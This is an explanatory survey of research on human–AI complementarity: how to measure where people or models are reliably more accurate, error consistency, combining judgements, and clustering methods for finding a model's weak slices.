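# Finding where people or AI models are reliably strong, and dividing work accordingly

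## Accuracy overall and accuracy on part of a task

People and AI models can now do many of the same jobs, such as reading a scan, checking a factual claim or spotting a traffic light in a blurred photograph. When both are available, somebody has to decide which of them handles each case, meaning each image, question, patient record or other item that needs a decision. Average accuracy is the usual guide, but it gives little help when the averages are close, because a person and a model can be equally accurate and still make their mistakes on different cases. Researchers therefore look for the parts of a task where one of the two is reliably stronger, and study whether anyone can recognise those parts in time to assign the work accordingly.

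### What to record

The work starts with cases whose correct answers are known, and which the person and the model have both answered without seeing each other's answers. The model must not have trained on these cases. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) require this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, since training on the test cases would make the model look better than it is. Each case then has one of four outcomes: both are right, only the person is right, only the model is right, or both are wrong.

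*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports such a record for 3,957 items, many of them tasks of overseeing AI systems, such as detecting deception or judging whether a plan is unsafe. Three people voted on each item. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% for the human vote and 65.3% for Anthropic's model Sonnet, but only the humans were right on 12.7% of the items and only the model on 15.5%. Both were right on about half, and both were wrong on 22%.

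Such counts are made in the hope of finding complementarity, where the human and the AI together do better than either alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property of a team on a given task and dataset, so the potential gain needs a separate measure. One such measure is the accuracy of the best possible assignment, in which every case goes to whoever gets it right. This assignment fails only where both are wrong, so its accuracy is 78.0% in the data of Shi and colleagues. That is 12.7 points higher than the better party alone. The gain always equals the share of cases that only the weaker party gets right, which is the smaller of the two one-sided shares.

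Giving part of a task to the side that is less accurate overall can still raise accuracy substantially. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a pair of fine-tuned language models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management pitches. Both were right on 24 pitches, only the models on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. The models were right on 63% of the pitches and the experts on 42%, but the best possible division of the pitches between them would raise accuracy to 78%.

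That figure is an upper limit, because making the choices requires already knowing the correct answers. It applies only when each case is sent to one party, which *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes from blending two answers to the same case. A team that discusses a case may settle on the correct answer even if both parties were wrong at first.

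Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Results varied widely. In one experiment on bird photographs, the model alone reached 73% accuracy, people alone 81%, and people with the model's advice 90%. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the model's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of the work each would do, and they showed a small average gain, with an uncertainty range that included a loss. The models are now old, and the experiments' designs may also have contributed to the poor average result. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI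 synergy*, a reanalysis of the same papers, points out that most of the studies gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

### A thousand images by day and by night

An invented example shows how dividing work can help. A person and a model each label the same 1,000 images, 600 from daytime and 400 from night. Day and night are regions, which are sets of cases that share features visible before anyone knows the correct answer. The model labels 95% of the day images and 65% of the night images correctly, while the person gets 80% and 85% right. The lower four rows of the table assume that errors are independent within each region, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely.

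| | Day (600) | Night (400) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 570 | 260 | 830 |
| Human right | 480 | 340 | 820 |
| Both right | 456 | 221 | 677 |
| Only the human right | 24 | 119 | 143 |
| Only the model right | 114 | 39 | 153 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 21 | 27 |

Overall the model scores 83% and the human 82%. If the model takes the daytime images and the human the night ones, they get 570 + 340 = 910 of the 1,000 images right, or 91%. That is 80 more than the model gets right alone, because the human corrects 119 of the model's errors at night but gets 39 images wrong that the model gets right. It is 90 more than the human gets right alone, because the model corrects 114 of the human's errors by day but gets 24 images wrong that the human gets right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive the general conditions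 for complementarity and trace it to this same ability of either party to identify and correct the other's errors.

The best possible assignment would score higher still, at 97.3%, because both parties are wrong on only 27 images. A rule that uses only the day/night label cannot reach that figure, because it must treat all daytime images alike and all night images alike. Of the four such rules, giving everything to the model scores 83%, everything to the human 82%, day to the model and night to the human 91%, and the reverse 74%. Choosing at random within day or night only averages these figures. The 91% rule gets 63 images wrong that the best assignment would get right. These are 24 daytime images that only the human gets right and 39 night images that only the model gets right, and the label does not distinguish them from other images in the same group. Finding them would take another visible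 feature, such as glare or fog, that goes along with one party's mistakes, and such a feature may not exist.

The 97.3% also depends on the assumption of independence. Suppose that the human also fails on every daytime image the model gets wrong, and that the model also fails on every night image the human gets wrong. The accuracies in the top two rows stay the same, but the best possible assignment drops to 91%, which the simple rule already achieves. If the two never fail on the same image, the best possible assignment rises to 100%. The joint record is needed to distinguish these cases, because each party's accuracy is the same in all of them, even region by region. Measures of error overlap are therefore based on the joint record. In practice, errors often coincide. In the data of Shi and colleagues, both parties failed on 22% of items, compared with about 13% expected under independence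 across the whole set.

Some divisions cannot help. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) split a task into regimes and assume that each party has a fixed rate of loss (the average size of its errors) within each regime. They also assume that the team's loss in a regime lies between those of its members. They prove that complementarity is then impossible if one party is at least as good as the other in every regime. If the human in the example got only 60% right at night, no day/night rule could improve on the model. A finer division still might, if the human remained more accurate than the model on, say, unlit roads.

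A human and an algorithm can do better together than either does alone even when both are weaker in the same regime. In one of Donahue and colleagues' numerical examples, both have higher losses in the same regime, yet the combination has an average loss of 0.45, against 0.50 for the algorithm and 0.75 for the human. The benefit depends on how much the gap between the two varies from regime to regime, and on whether the team relies more on the better party in each.

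### Regions without a ready label

In the example, a camera's clock supplies the label. Usually nobody knows beforehand which feature matters, so researchers have to search for it. Many use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a case, built so that similar cases get similar lists. Each list marks a point in a space. Google's *Embeddings*, part of a machine learning course, explains that the distance between two points represents how similar the items are. Clustering automatically sorts cases into groups that lie close together in this space. Applied to the 1,000 images, it might return a group of dark pictures without labeling it "night".

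A cluster counts as a region only if a test can tell whether a new case falls inside it. Mozannar and colleagues define each region by a centre point in the embedding space and a distance from it, and give it a description in words and a decision on whether to follow the AI. Sorting past cases by who got them right would give much purer groups, but new cases can't be sorted that way because nobody knows yet who will get them right.

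Other methods search over named features. *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) fits a decision tree, a series of simple tests on features, to human errors on the CAMELYON16 pathology images. Most of those errors fall into one branch. In that branch, a model trained without regard to the human had a 29% error rate, while one trained to work alongside the human made no errors.

### Four questions to keep apart

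Dividing work by day and night looks easy because the errors differ, the clock shows where they differ, one word describes each part, and the pattern stays the same. On real tasks, these are separate conditions, and meeting one doesn't guarantee the others.

Finding out whether the errors differ requires counting outcomes over enough cases to rule out chance. Over 400 night images, the human's 20-point lead has a standard error of about 3 points. Over 20 images, the standard error would be about 13 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

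Predicting whether the human or the model will be right on a given item has proved much harder. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and human-model pairing, each with several rules for choosing between the two answers. Even the best rule for each combination, picked in hindsight, averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate party working alone, while the best possible assignment would have scored more than ten points above that party. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) had less room for improvement, because the humans were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. Its best rule added 0.4 points to the model's 68.9% accuracy, too small an effect for the study to establish. The model's confidence was distributed similarly across its right and wrong answers, so it was little help in deciding when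 to turn to a person.

Better confidence estimates would not necessarily fix this. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the actual frequency of correct answers, so a model that reported 83% on every one of the 1,000 images would be perfectly calibrated while giving no information about its accuracy on night images. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a stronger result for yes-or-no decisions. Any fixed rule for combining the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties will do worse than the least accurate party in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same party. Such a rule may depart from that party only when another is completely certain. Combining can do worse because answers a party gives with 95% confidence may not be right 95% of the time among the cases where another party gave a particular answer.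 A guarantee against this requires more information, such as a joint record of the parties' answers and the outcomes, but the theorem does not show that combining judgements usually fails.

Someone who has located a difference may still describe it wrongly, and a description that is true of many cases can be too loose to assign work by. If a model does poorly when contrast is low, for example, the label "night" is nearly right, but it sends well-lit streets at night to the human and leaves dark tunnels at noon with the model. Xu and colleagues describe several plausible patterns. On one set of deception tasks, people caught social manipulation and the model caught technical threats. On a set of search questions, people did well when a single lookup was enough, and the model did well when the answer took several steps. Shi and colleagues later used such patterns to route new items by their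 content. This recovered more of the cases where only the humans were right than a rule based on how consistently the model answered, but it also discarded more of the model's correct answers.

Finally, the difference may not last. Suppose a new version of the model gets 90% right at night. The old rule still yields 91%, but the model alone would now reach 93%, so dividing the work, which used to gain eight points, now loses two. How likely this is depends on where the difference came from. Rastogi and colleagues list many possible sources, including access to different information and different past experience. A model that has seen too few night images may catch up after retraining, but a doctor who can see the patient keeps an advantage over a model that gets only the record, as long as the record leaves out what the doctor sees.

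### Why not simply score every case

A system can also estimate who is more likely to be right in each case. Learning to defer, for example, trains a system to choose between the model's answer and a human's. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that such methods would suit them if accuracy were the only goal, but they chose regions because people had to understand the advice.

People can inspect a region, for example by pulling up the 400 night images, counting the four outcomes, and noticing that half the model's errors come from one dirty lens. A driver can remember to distrust the model after dark. An employer can make this a rule, and a colleague can check whether people follow it. Scores for individual images, such as 0.62 for one and 0.58 for the next, are hard to use in any of these ways, even when they are the more accurate guide.

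The drawback is that a region treats unlike cases alike, which worsens the results on 63 images in the example. Mozannar and colleagues limit this problem by accepting a region only if the same choice, human or AI, is better for at least a set share of its cases. They also set a minimum and maximum size for each region.

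## How much human and model errors overlap

Two doctors who are each right 90% of the time will agree on most patients even if they reason in unrelated ways, simply because both are usually right. Raw agreement therefore overstates how similar two decision makers are. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure they call error consistency. They start from the observed agreement, which is the share of cases that both parties get right or both get wrong. They then compare it with the agreement that two independent parties with the same accuracies, p and q, would reach by chance:

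expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means the errors coincide as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they coincide less often. A value of 1 means the two parties fail on exactly the same cases, which is possible only if they are equally accurate. The formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare raters. Here it is applied only to whether each answer is right, so two parties who give different wrong answers still count as agreeing.

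For the thousand day and night images, the expected agreement is 0.83 × 0.82 + 0.17 × 0.18 = 0.711. The observed agreement is 0.704, since both parties are right on 677 images and both wrong on 27. Error consistency is therefore about −0.02. That value makes the two parties' errors look almost unrelated, and nobody would guess from it that a simple rule gains eight points over the better party.

The difference between observed and expected agreement is twice the covariance of the two parties' successes, which measures how much they rise and fall together. From day to night, the model's score drops by 30 points while the human's rises by only 5, and the covariance depends on the product of these two changes. If the human scored 82% at all hours, error consistency would be exactly zero, but the day/night rule would still gain almost seven points, because its gain depends on who is ahead in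 each region and by how much.

Error consistency and the two accuracies together determine exactly how accurate the best possible assignment is, but we can't tell from them whether any visible feature helps to reach it. In the example's two variants, error consistency is about 0.41 when errors coincide as much as they can and −0.21 when they never do, yet the day/night rule scores the same in both.

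### Measurements on older and newer models

Geirhos and colleagues used images that are hard to recognise: silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, and sixteen image-recognition networks classified the same images. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network of the time. Error consistency was much higher between networks than between people, and it reached 0.79 on line drawings for one pair of networks with quite different designs.

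Those networks date from the 2010s, and some newer models make errors that are more like people's. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for models trained on very large collections of web images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 80 of the older silhouettes to 45 models. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers. Four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched the consistency between people, and the median for the other 30 was 78% of that level.

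With so few images, small differences between individual models mean little. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) adds confidence intervals to an earlier comparison of this kind, and every model's interval overlaps with those of the models ranked next to it. Even with these intervals, people in that comparison still agreed more with each other than with the models.

Overlap also varies greatly between tasks. The formula gives about 0.39 for the counts from Shi and colleagues and about 0.03 for the 89 management pitches. At fixed accuracies, a higher value means that the human and the model are both wrong in more cases, so dividing the work helps less.

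### Cases that are hard for everyone

Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as a necessary but not sufficient sign of similar strategies. A simpler cause is that some cases are hard for everyone. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (October 2026), Beaumaster and Schrater measured how strongly this affects people, using three datasets in which many people judged the same items: small photographs (CIFAR-10H), clips of actors portraying emotions (CREMA-D), and forecasting questions from the Good Judgment Project. Three people judging the same photograph were all wrong 39 times as often as independent judges of the same accuracy would be. For both the clips and the forecasting questions, the figure was 2.7 times.

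Readers' errors can overlap more than independence would predict even when no reader copies another. Suppose each item has its own probability of error, the same for all three readers, and readers err independently on any given item. The chance that all three fail on an item is then the cube of its error probability. Whenever items differ in difficulty, the average of these cubes is larger than the cube of the average error rate, which is the joint failure rate we would expect if errors were independent across the whole set.

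Suppose, as a simplification, that all errors fall on a fraction f of the items, and that each of three readers independently fails on those items with probability e. All three then fail on f × e³ of the items, while independence across all items predicts (f × e)³, so the ratio is 1/f². A ratio of 39 corresponds to errors confined to 16% of the items, and a ratio of 2.7 to errors spread over 61%. Real difficulty varies more gradually, but the figures suggest that most labelling mistakes fall on a small minority of photographs, while mistakes about emotions and forecasts are spread over a larger share of the items.

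Seeing each other's answers appears to increase the overlap further. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than question difficulty and individual accuracy would predict. Members of the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. This is only an association, since people may not have joined teams at random. Still, it is a good reason to collect human answers before showing anyone the model's.

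Copies of one language model also share errors. Beaumaster and Schrater had five models infer, from the transcript of a card game, which of two conventions a player used for giving hints. When the transcript contained some evidence, the error rate fell from 32% for GPT-5.4-mini to 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that three copies were all wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. If their errors were independent, those chances would be 3.4% and 0.15%. Difficulty shared across models explained most of the excess. The rest was specific to each model and was larger for the more accurate ones. The analysis did not pair people with models, so it doesn't show how much of this difficulty they share.

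### What people find hard and what models find hard

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) directly compares people and models on 10,000 photographs from the same CIFAR-10 collection. Single annotators chose the correct label out of ten about 82% of the time. Thirteen models trained on similarly imperfect human labels scored between 84.5% and 90.0%. Despite this training, the models' errors were much more like each other's than like people's.

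One of the weaker models, with 85.0% accuracy, shared more errors with a second model than with an annotator. It and the annotator were both wrong on 4.2% of the images, compared with 2.7% if their errors were independent, which gives an error consistency of about 0.1. It and the second model, which had 90.0% accuracy, were both wrong on 7.7%, compared with 1.5% under independence, which gives an error consistency of 0.56. The best possible assignment of images would therefore reach 95.8% accuracy with the annotator but only 92.3% with the second model, even though the second model is eight points more accurate than the annotator.

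Liu and colleagues then sorted the images by difficulty. When they ordered them by a model's confidence, the models' accuracy rose steeply with confidence and people's hardly changed, with fitted slopes of 1.00 for models and 0.11 for people. The results were almost the same when they ordered the images by how many other models got them right. People were more accurate than the models on the images where the models were least confident, so on this task low model confidence is a reason to ask a person, who may find the image easy. The researchers also ordered the images by human difficulty, using the time people took and how much at least 47 annotators disagreed. Both people and models did worse on the images that were harder by these measures. An image that is hard for people is thus likely to be hard for a model too, so a person's doubt is a poor reason to trust the model on this task.

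Replacing the model's answer with the annotator's whenever the model's confidence was 0.6 or lower raised accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points. The best second model raised it by 1.1 to 2.4 points. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold by comparing accuracies on the test images. Confidence was also a much better guide here than on Shi and colleagues' newer oversight tasks.

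Some of the difference between people's errors and models' errors probably reflects human carelessness. A majority vote of three annotators reached 91.0% accuracy, which removes about half of a single annotator's errors. Because slips of attention have little to do with what an image shows, they reduce the overlap with a model's errors. This raises the accuracy of the best possible division of images between people and models, but it doesn't create a group of images that someone could identify in advance as one where either is reliably stronger.

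### How weak a useful partner can be

In Liu and colleagues' data, pairing a model with a person worked better than pairing it with a second model, even though the person was less accurate than the second model. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) works out when this happens. It uses a stricter definition of complementarity than usual, requiring a human-model pair to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of models.

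The study used 1,200 photographs, each distorted at four levels of noise, which gave 4,800 images in 16 categories. Each of 145 people labelled 200 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five networks, each with four amounts of extra training on noisy images, gave a probability for every category. A statistical model then learned from images with known labels how to combine two parties' answers and confidence.

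The statistical model treats each party as having an internal score for every possible label. Let h and m stand for how far the correct label's score tends to exceed the others, relative to the noise, for the human and the machine. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise in their scores. The strength of the combined signal is then

√[(h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)]

and for two machines of equal strength m whose noise has correlation ρ′, it is

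m × √[2 / (1 + ρ′)]

A stronger signal always means higher accuracy. If the human and the machine are equally good, the mixed pair is more accurate whenever ρ is smaller than ρ′, because less correlated noise cancels out better. If the human is weaker, a lower correlation can make up for the poorer signal only up to a point. Steyvers and colleagues give an example with correlations of 0.33 between human and machine (ρ) and 0.71 between machines (ρ′). With these values, the mixed pair is more accurate only if h is more than about 72% of m. If there were no correlation between human and machine, 41% would be enough.

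The bound is for deciding whether the second opinion should come from a person or from another machine. It does not apply to the easier test of whether the combination beats each party alone. By the first formula, the ideal combination is never worse than the better party, and it is strictly better unless the weaker signal is exactly ρ times the stronger one. This assumes that the statistical model is correct and is well estimated from a joint record, so it does not conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem of Peng and colleagues.

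The estimated correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a network, around 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. Across 320 comparisons, pairs of a person and a network performed best only when the two were fairly close in accuracy. Pairing a person with AlexNet, the weakest network, was not always better than pairing two people.

Much of the benefit came from knowing how sure each party was. At the heaviest distortion, mixed pairs were right on 74.8% of the images when the combination used both parties' confidence and corrected for the labels each tended to confuse, and on 63.6% when it did neither. All five network designs date from the 2010s. The formulas also apply to newer models, but the band would be narrower for a model whose scores correlate more closely with people's.

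### Diagnoses by physicians and language models

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) studied medical diagnosis, a task with thousands of possible answers. They used 2,133 written patient cases and 40,762 responses from physicians, more than half of whom were still in training. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five possible diagnoses per case.

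The models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. A single physician listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases a given model missed, compared with 51% of all cases, so the cases the models missed were also harder than average for physicians. The comparison somewhat understates what physicians can add, because they could enter just one diagnosis while the models always gave five. Groups of five physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases a model missed.

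It also mattered whether two parties who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, which error consistency doesn't measure. Two language models often ranked the same wrong diagnosis first, while a physician and a model did so less often. Zöller and colleagues combined ranked lists of diagnoses by giving each diagnosis points for its rank, weighted by the past accuracy of its source. Because people and models often give different wrong answers, the correct diagnosis tends to get the most points. One physician and one model together did better than either alone, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

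The editors of the case collection may have preferred instructive cases to routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they found as an upper bound for clinical practice. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current models are much stronger, so the share of model misses that a physician would catch needs to be measured again.

### Why the errors differ

Rastogi and colleagues sort the possible causes by the stage of a decision where they arise. In processing, people are worse than models at noticing small differences between numbers, but they reason about cause and effect, which can help in unfamiliar situations and mislead them when they have seen only a few examples. A person may also judge the same case differently on another day, which a standard model does not do. Differences in experience are easier to connect with regions. A model may have learned from a huge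 number of past cases with a few recorded facts about each, while a person has seen far fewer cases but knows much more about the surrounding world.

When a person and a model have different information, it may be better to combine their answers than to divide cases between them. Rastogi and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on ten inputs, some visible to both the human and the model and the rest split evenly between them. When the two shared few inputs, the best joint predictions mostly blended both answers on each case, since each had information the other lacked. When they shared most inputs, choosing one or the other for each case became more important.

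People and models may also pursue different objectives, which can make their joint record misleading. A loan officer may care about keeping a client as well as about the risk of default. In a case that Rastogi and colleagues take from earlier research, a hospital tool predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their need for care, which led to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones. If researchers score a doctor and such a tool against recorded costs, a doctor who correctly identifies a very sick patient with low past spending is marked wrong. The model would then appear stronger on such patients, and dividing work by that record would send it the patients whose needs it is likely to underestimate.

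## Clustering a model's errors

A model that gets 170 of a thousand images wrong may fail mostly in a few recognisable situations, or its errors may be scattered. Slice discovery automatically searches for slices, which are groups of similar cases on which the model does worse than its average. The search uses the model's answers and the correct ones but no human answers, so it can show where the model needs help but not whether a person would do better there.

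### Why similarity and errors have to go together

One simple approach is to cluster all the cases by their embeddings and then measure the error rate in each cluster, but this can miss a weakness entirely. For the thousand day and night images, the embedding might mainly reflect what each picture shows, so that the clusters are cars, cyclists and shop fronts. If 60% of the pictures in each cluster are daytime ones, the model's error rate will be about 17% in every cluster, even though it is worse at night. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding the size of the model's error to each embedding, as one more number, often doesn't solve the problem. This is probably because the hundreds of other numbers outweigh it.

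Another approach is to cluster only the errors. According to *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), most slice discovery algorithms start from a set of error cases. A recent example is *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that first predict named features, such as dark skin in a photograph of a mole, and then use them to make a diagnosis. It groups the misclassified cases in which the model got the same features wrong. This helps to explain the errors, but it gives no error rate.

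A cluster has to include similar images that the model got right, because errors alone don't show how often it fails. Suppose that 20 of the 170 errors are pictures of buses. If the thousand images include 25 buses, the model fails on 80% of them, but if they include 400, it fails on only 5%, and buses are among its strengths. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with a model that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returned only the other 10% would make the model look wrong on all of them.

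### Domino: one model for looks, labels and predictions

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, clusters the cases a model got right together with those it got wrong, but lets the errors influence the grouping. It first embeds each case. For photographs it uses CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images and their captions to give matching images and text similar embeddings.

The second step fits a mixture model, which treats every case as coming from one of several clusters. Each cluster has a share of the cases, a typical embedding with a certain spread around it, and two sets of frequencies, one for the true labels of its cases and one for the labels the model predicted. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how strongly each case belongs to each cluster and updating the clusters to match. It maximises

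log-likelihood = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here Sⱼ is cluster j, and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, true label and predicted label of case i. The weight γ sets how much error counts relative to similarity. At γ = 0 the last two factors equal 1, and the method is ordinary clustering by similarity. As γ grows, the clusters approach the cells of a table of true against predicted labels, with all the false alarms in one cluster however different they look.

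Suppose a model misses a bird in a photograph, and two clusters of equal size contain the same share of birds. The photograph's embedding is 100 times as likely under cluster A as under cluster B, but the model predicts "no bird" for only 10% of the images in A and for 90% of those in B. With γ = 0, the odds are 100 to 1 that the photograph belongs to A, and with γ = 1 they are still about 11 to 1. With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the odds are about 35 million to 1 for B. This weight is less extreme than it looks, because the embedding contributes 128 factors to the likelihood even after compression, while the true label and the prediction contribute only one each.

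The mixture produces some clusters of mostly right answers and some of mostly wrong ones. Eyuboglu and colleagues fitted 25 clusters and kept those where the frequencies of true and predicted labels differed most. False alarms and misses cancel out in this measure, so a cluster with equal numbers of each would show no difference. To keep false alarms and misses apart, the fitting starts from clusters that each hold almost only one kind of outcome. A final step picks a phrase for each cluster by comparing the cluster with embedded text.

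A Domino cluster can't yet be used to assign work, because membership depends partly on the true label, which is unknown for a new case. For example, a missed bird and a correctly recognised empty sky both get the prediction "no bird", so without the label only the embedding can separate them. Anyone who sorts new cases into clusters without the label will include correct answers that the label had kept out, and will have to measure the error rate again.

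PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, instead shrinks the embedding so that it doesn't outweigh the information about errors. It takes images of a single true class and compresses the classifier's own internal representation of them to two coordinates. It then adds a third number, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight. Low confidence in the correct class usually means an error, so one of the three numbers now indicates errors. PlaneSpot clusters these points with an ordinary mixture model, choosing the number of clusters by a statistical criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises every extra cluster. It then ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

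### Recovering known slices

Real datasets rarely come with a list of a model's weaknesses, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings around slices they already knew. In some, one kind of case was rare in the training data. In others, the training labels for one kind of case were often wrong. In others, a misleading feature went along with the label, as when most birds appear against the sky. They kept a setting only if the trained model was at least ten points less accurate on the slice than elsewhere. Of the settings, 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity.

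Domino recovered 36% of the slices, 12 points more than earlier methods. The score depended only on how many of the ten cases that best fitted a cluster belonged to the known slice, so a cluster could score well while leaving out most of the slice. On the other hand, a trained model may have further weaknesses that nobody labelled, and finding those does not raise a method's score.

The mixture model helped most with rare and mislabelled kinds of photograph. On average, 64% of its top ten cases belonged to the slice, about twice the share for the next best method using the same embeddings. When a misleading feature caused the errors, sorting photographs by true and predicted label worked better. For example, a model that mistakes sky for birds will report birds in empty skies, so its false alarms already make up the slice.

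Plumb and colleagues set a stricter test with computer-generated images of simple shapes. They trained models to be almost always wrong inside one to three planted slices and almost always right outside them. A slice counted as found if clusters that were each at least 80% pure together covered at least 80% of it. PlaneSpot found 88% of the slices on average and Domino 64%. On ordinary photographs, even with both limits lowered to 50%, the figures were 48% and 38%. All the methods tested did worse when a model had more slices to find, often because they merged several into one cluster. Both sets of tests come from the inventors of a competing method, and planted slices may differ from natural ones. Even a recovered slice can mislead the people who look at it, as Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*

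### Language models and the skills that questions test

A language model's answers may cover thousands of topics, and two questions with similar wording may call for different skills. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore clusters descriptions of the skills rather than the questions. A language model reads each benchmark question with its solution and writes a phrase describing the skill the question tests, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". A second model turns the phrase into an embedding.

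EvalTree then divides the embeddings into groups, and keeps dividing each group until it reaches single questions. At each step it tries two to ten groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and best separated groups. A language model then names the nodes of the resulting tree from the bottom up, summarising the names below each one. The nodes include both solved and failed questions, so the model's accuracy can be calculated for each node. On the MATH benchmark of competition mathematics, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the questions on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those in the trigonometry group.

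A node counts as weak if its accuracy is significantly below a user-set threshold at the 5% level, and the same is true of every child node with at least 20 questions. If a model is poor at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic within it, "algebra" is too broad, and the search moves down a level. The reverse test, for accuracy above the threshold, identifies strong nodes. With a threshold of 50%, a node of five questions, the smallest size allowed, counts as weak only if the model fails all five. With a threshold of 80%, a node needs at least 14 questions to count as strong, even if the model answers them all correctly. The tests do not correct for the number of nodes examined, so some nodes will pass by chance.

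Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two simpler methods. TextDiff shows a language model 50 failed and 50 solved questions and asks how the two sets differ. QualEval sorts the questions into a flat list of 20 skills. To test which method recovers true weaknesses, the researchers made up ten for an imaginary model and simulated its answers. The model had a 70% chance of correctly answering a question that involved none of the ten, and each weakness a question involved multiplied that chance by 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the run. At most list lengths, EvalTree's list matched the true weaknesses better than the best list from either other method. One of the ten weaknesses was Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. EvalTree identified the formulas specifically, while the other two methods listed polynomials or equations in general.

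The researchers also built trees from part of each benchmark, then sorted the remaining questions into them by choosing the nearest group at each level. Accuracy on the questions assigned to weak nodes was generally below the threshold. This check pools all the weak nodes, so it does not show that each one stays weak on new questions.

A weak node may also reflect the scoring rather than the model. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models at a node on ethical and sensitive communication. Many of the requests there were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied. Nodes made of whole questions also cannot show which part of an answer went wrong. *CRAFT* (2026) instead clusters pairs, each made up of a question and one grading criterion.

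### Letting the model's answers choose the groups

EvalTree groups questions without using the tested model's answers. If a model fails whenever a problem contains large numbers, its errors will therefore be scattered across algebra, geometry and other topics. To avoid this, *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose several ways to divide the questions at each node, for example by topic or by type of reasoning. The language model reads the questions and their reference answers but not the tested models' answers. *TIDE* then uses the tested models' scores to choose which division to keep.

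A division scores well if each model's results become more uniform within the groups and different models' averages move further apart. For right and wrong answers, the gain in uniformity is the drop in p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. Before the day and night division, the model's p(1 − p) is 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.1411. Afterwards, the weighted average across the two groups is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.1195, a gain of 0.0216. Dividing the same images into cars, cyclists and shop fronts, each with 83% accuracy, would gain nothing. A further factor penalises very unequal groups.

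The researchers built TIDE's trees from 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks and used another 1,500 from each for testing. For five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, they ranked the weak groups by severity on each half separately. Across the 20 model-benchmark pairs, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 for TIDE and from −0.87 to 1.00 for EvalTree. On the test questions, accuracy in TIDE's weak groups was 1.4 to 37.9 points below the model's average, and this gap was larger than EvalTree's in 19 of the 20 pairs.

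These are the most direct tests of whether such clusters hold up on new questions, but they are easy to overrate. With only four groups to rank, a random order would reach a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six. Some of the groups also look small. On contract law, GPT-5.4 scored 88.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.8%, which match eight and seven right answers out of nine.

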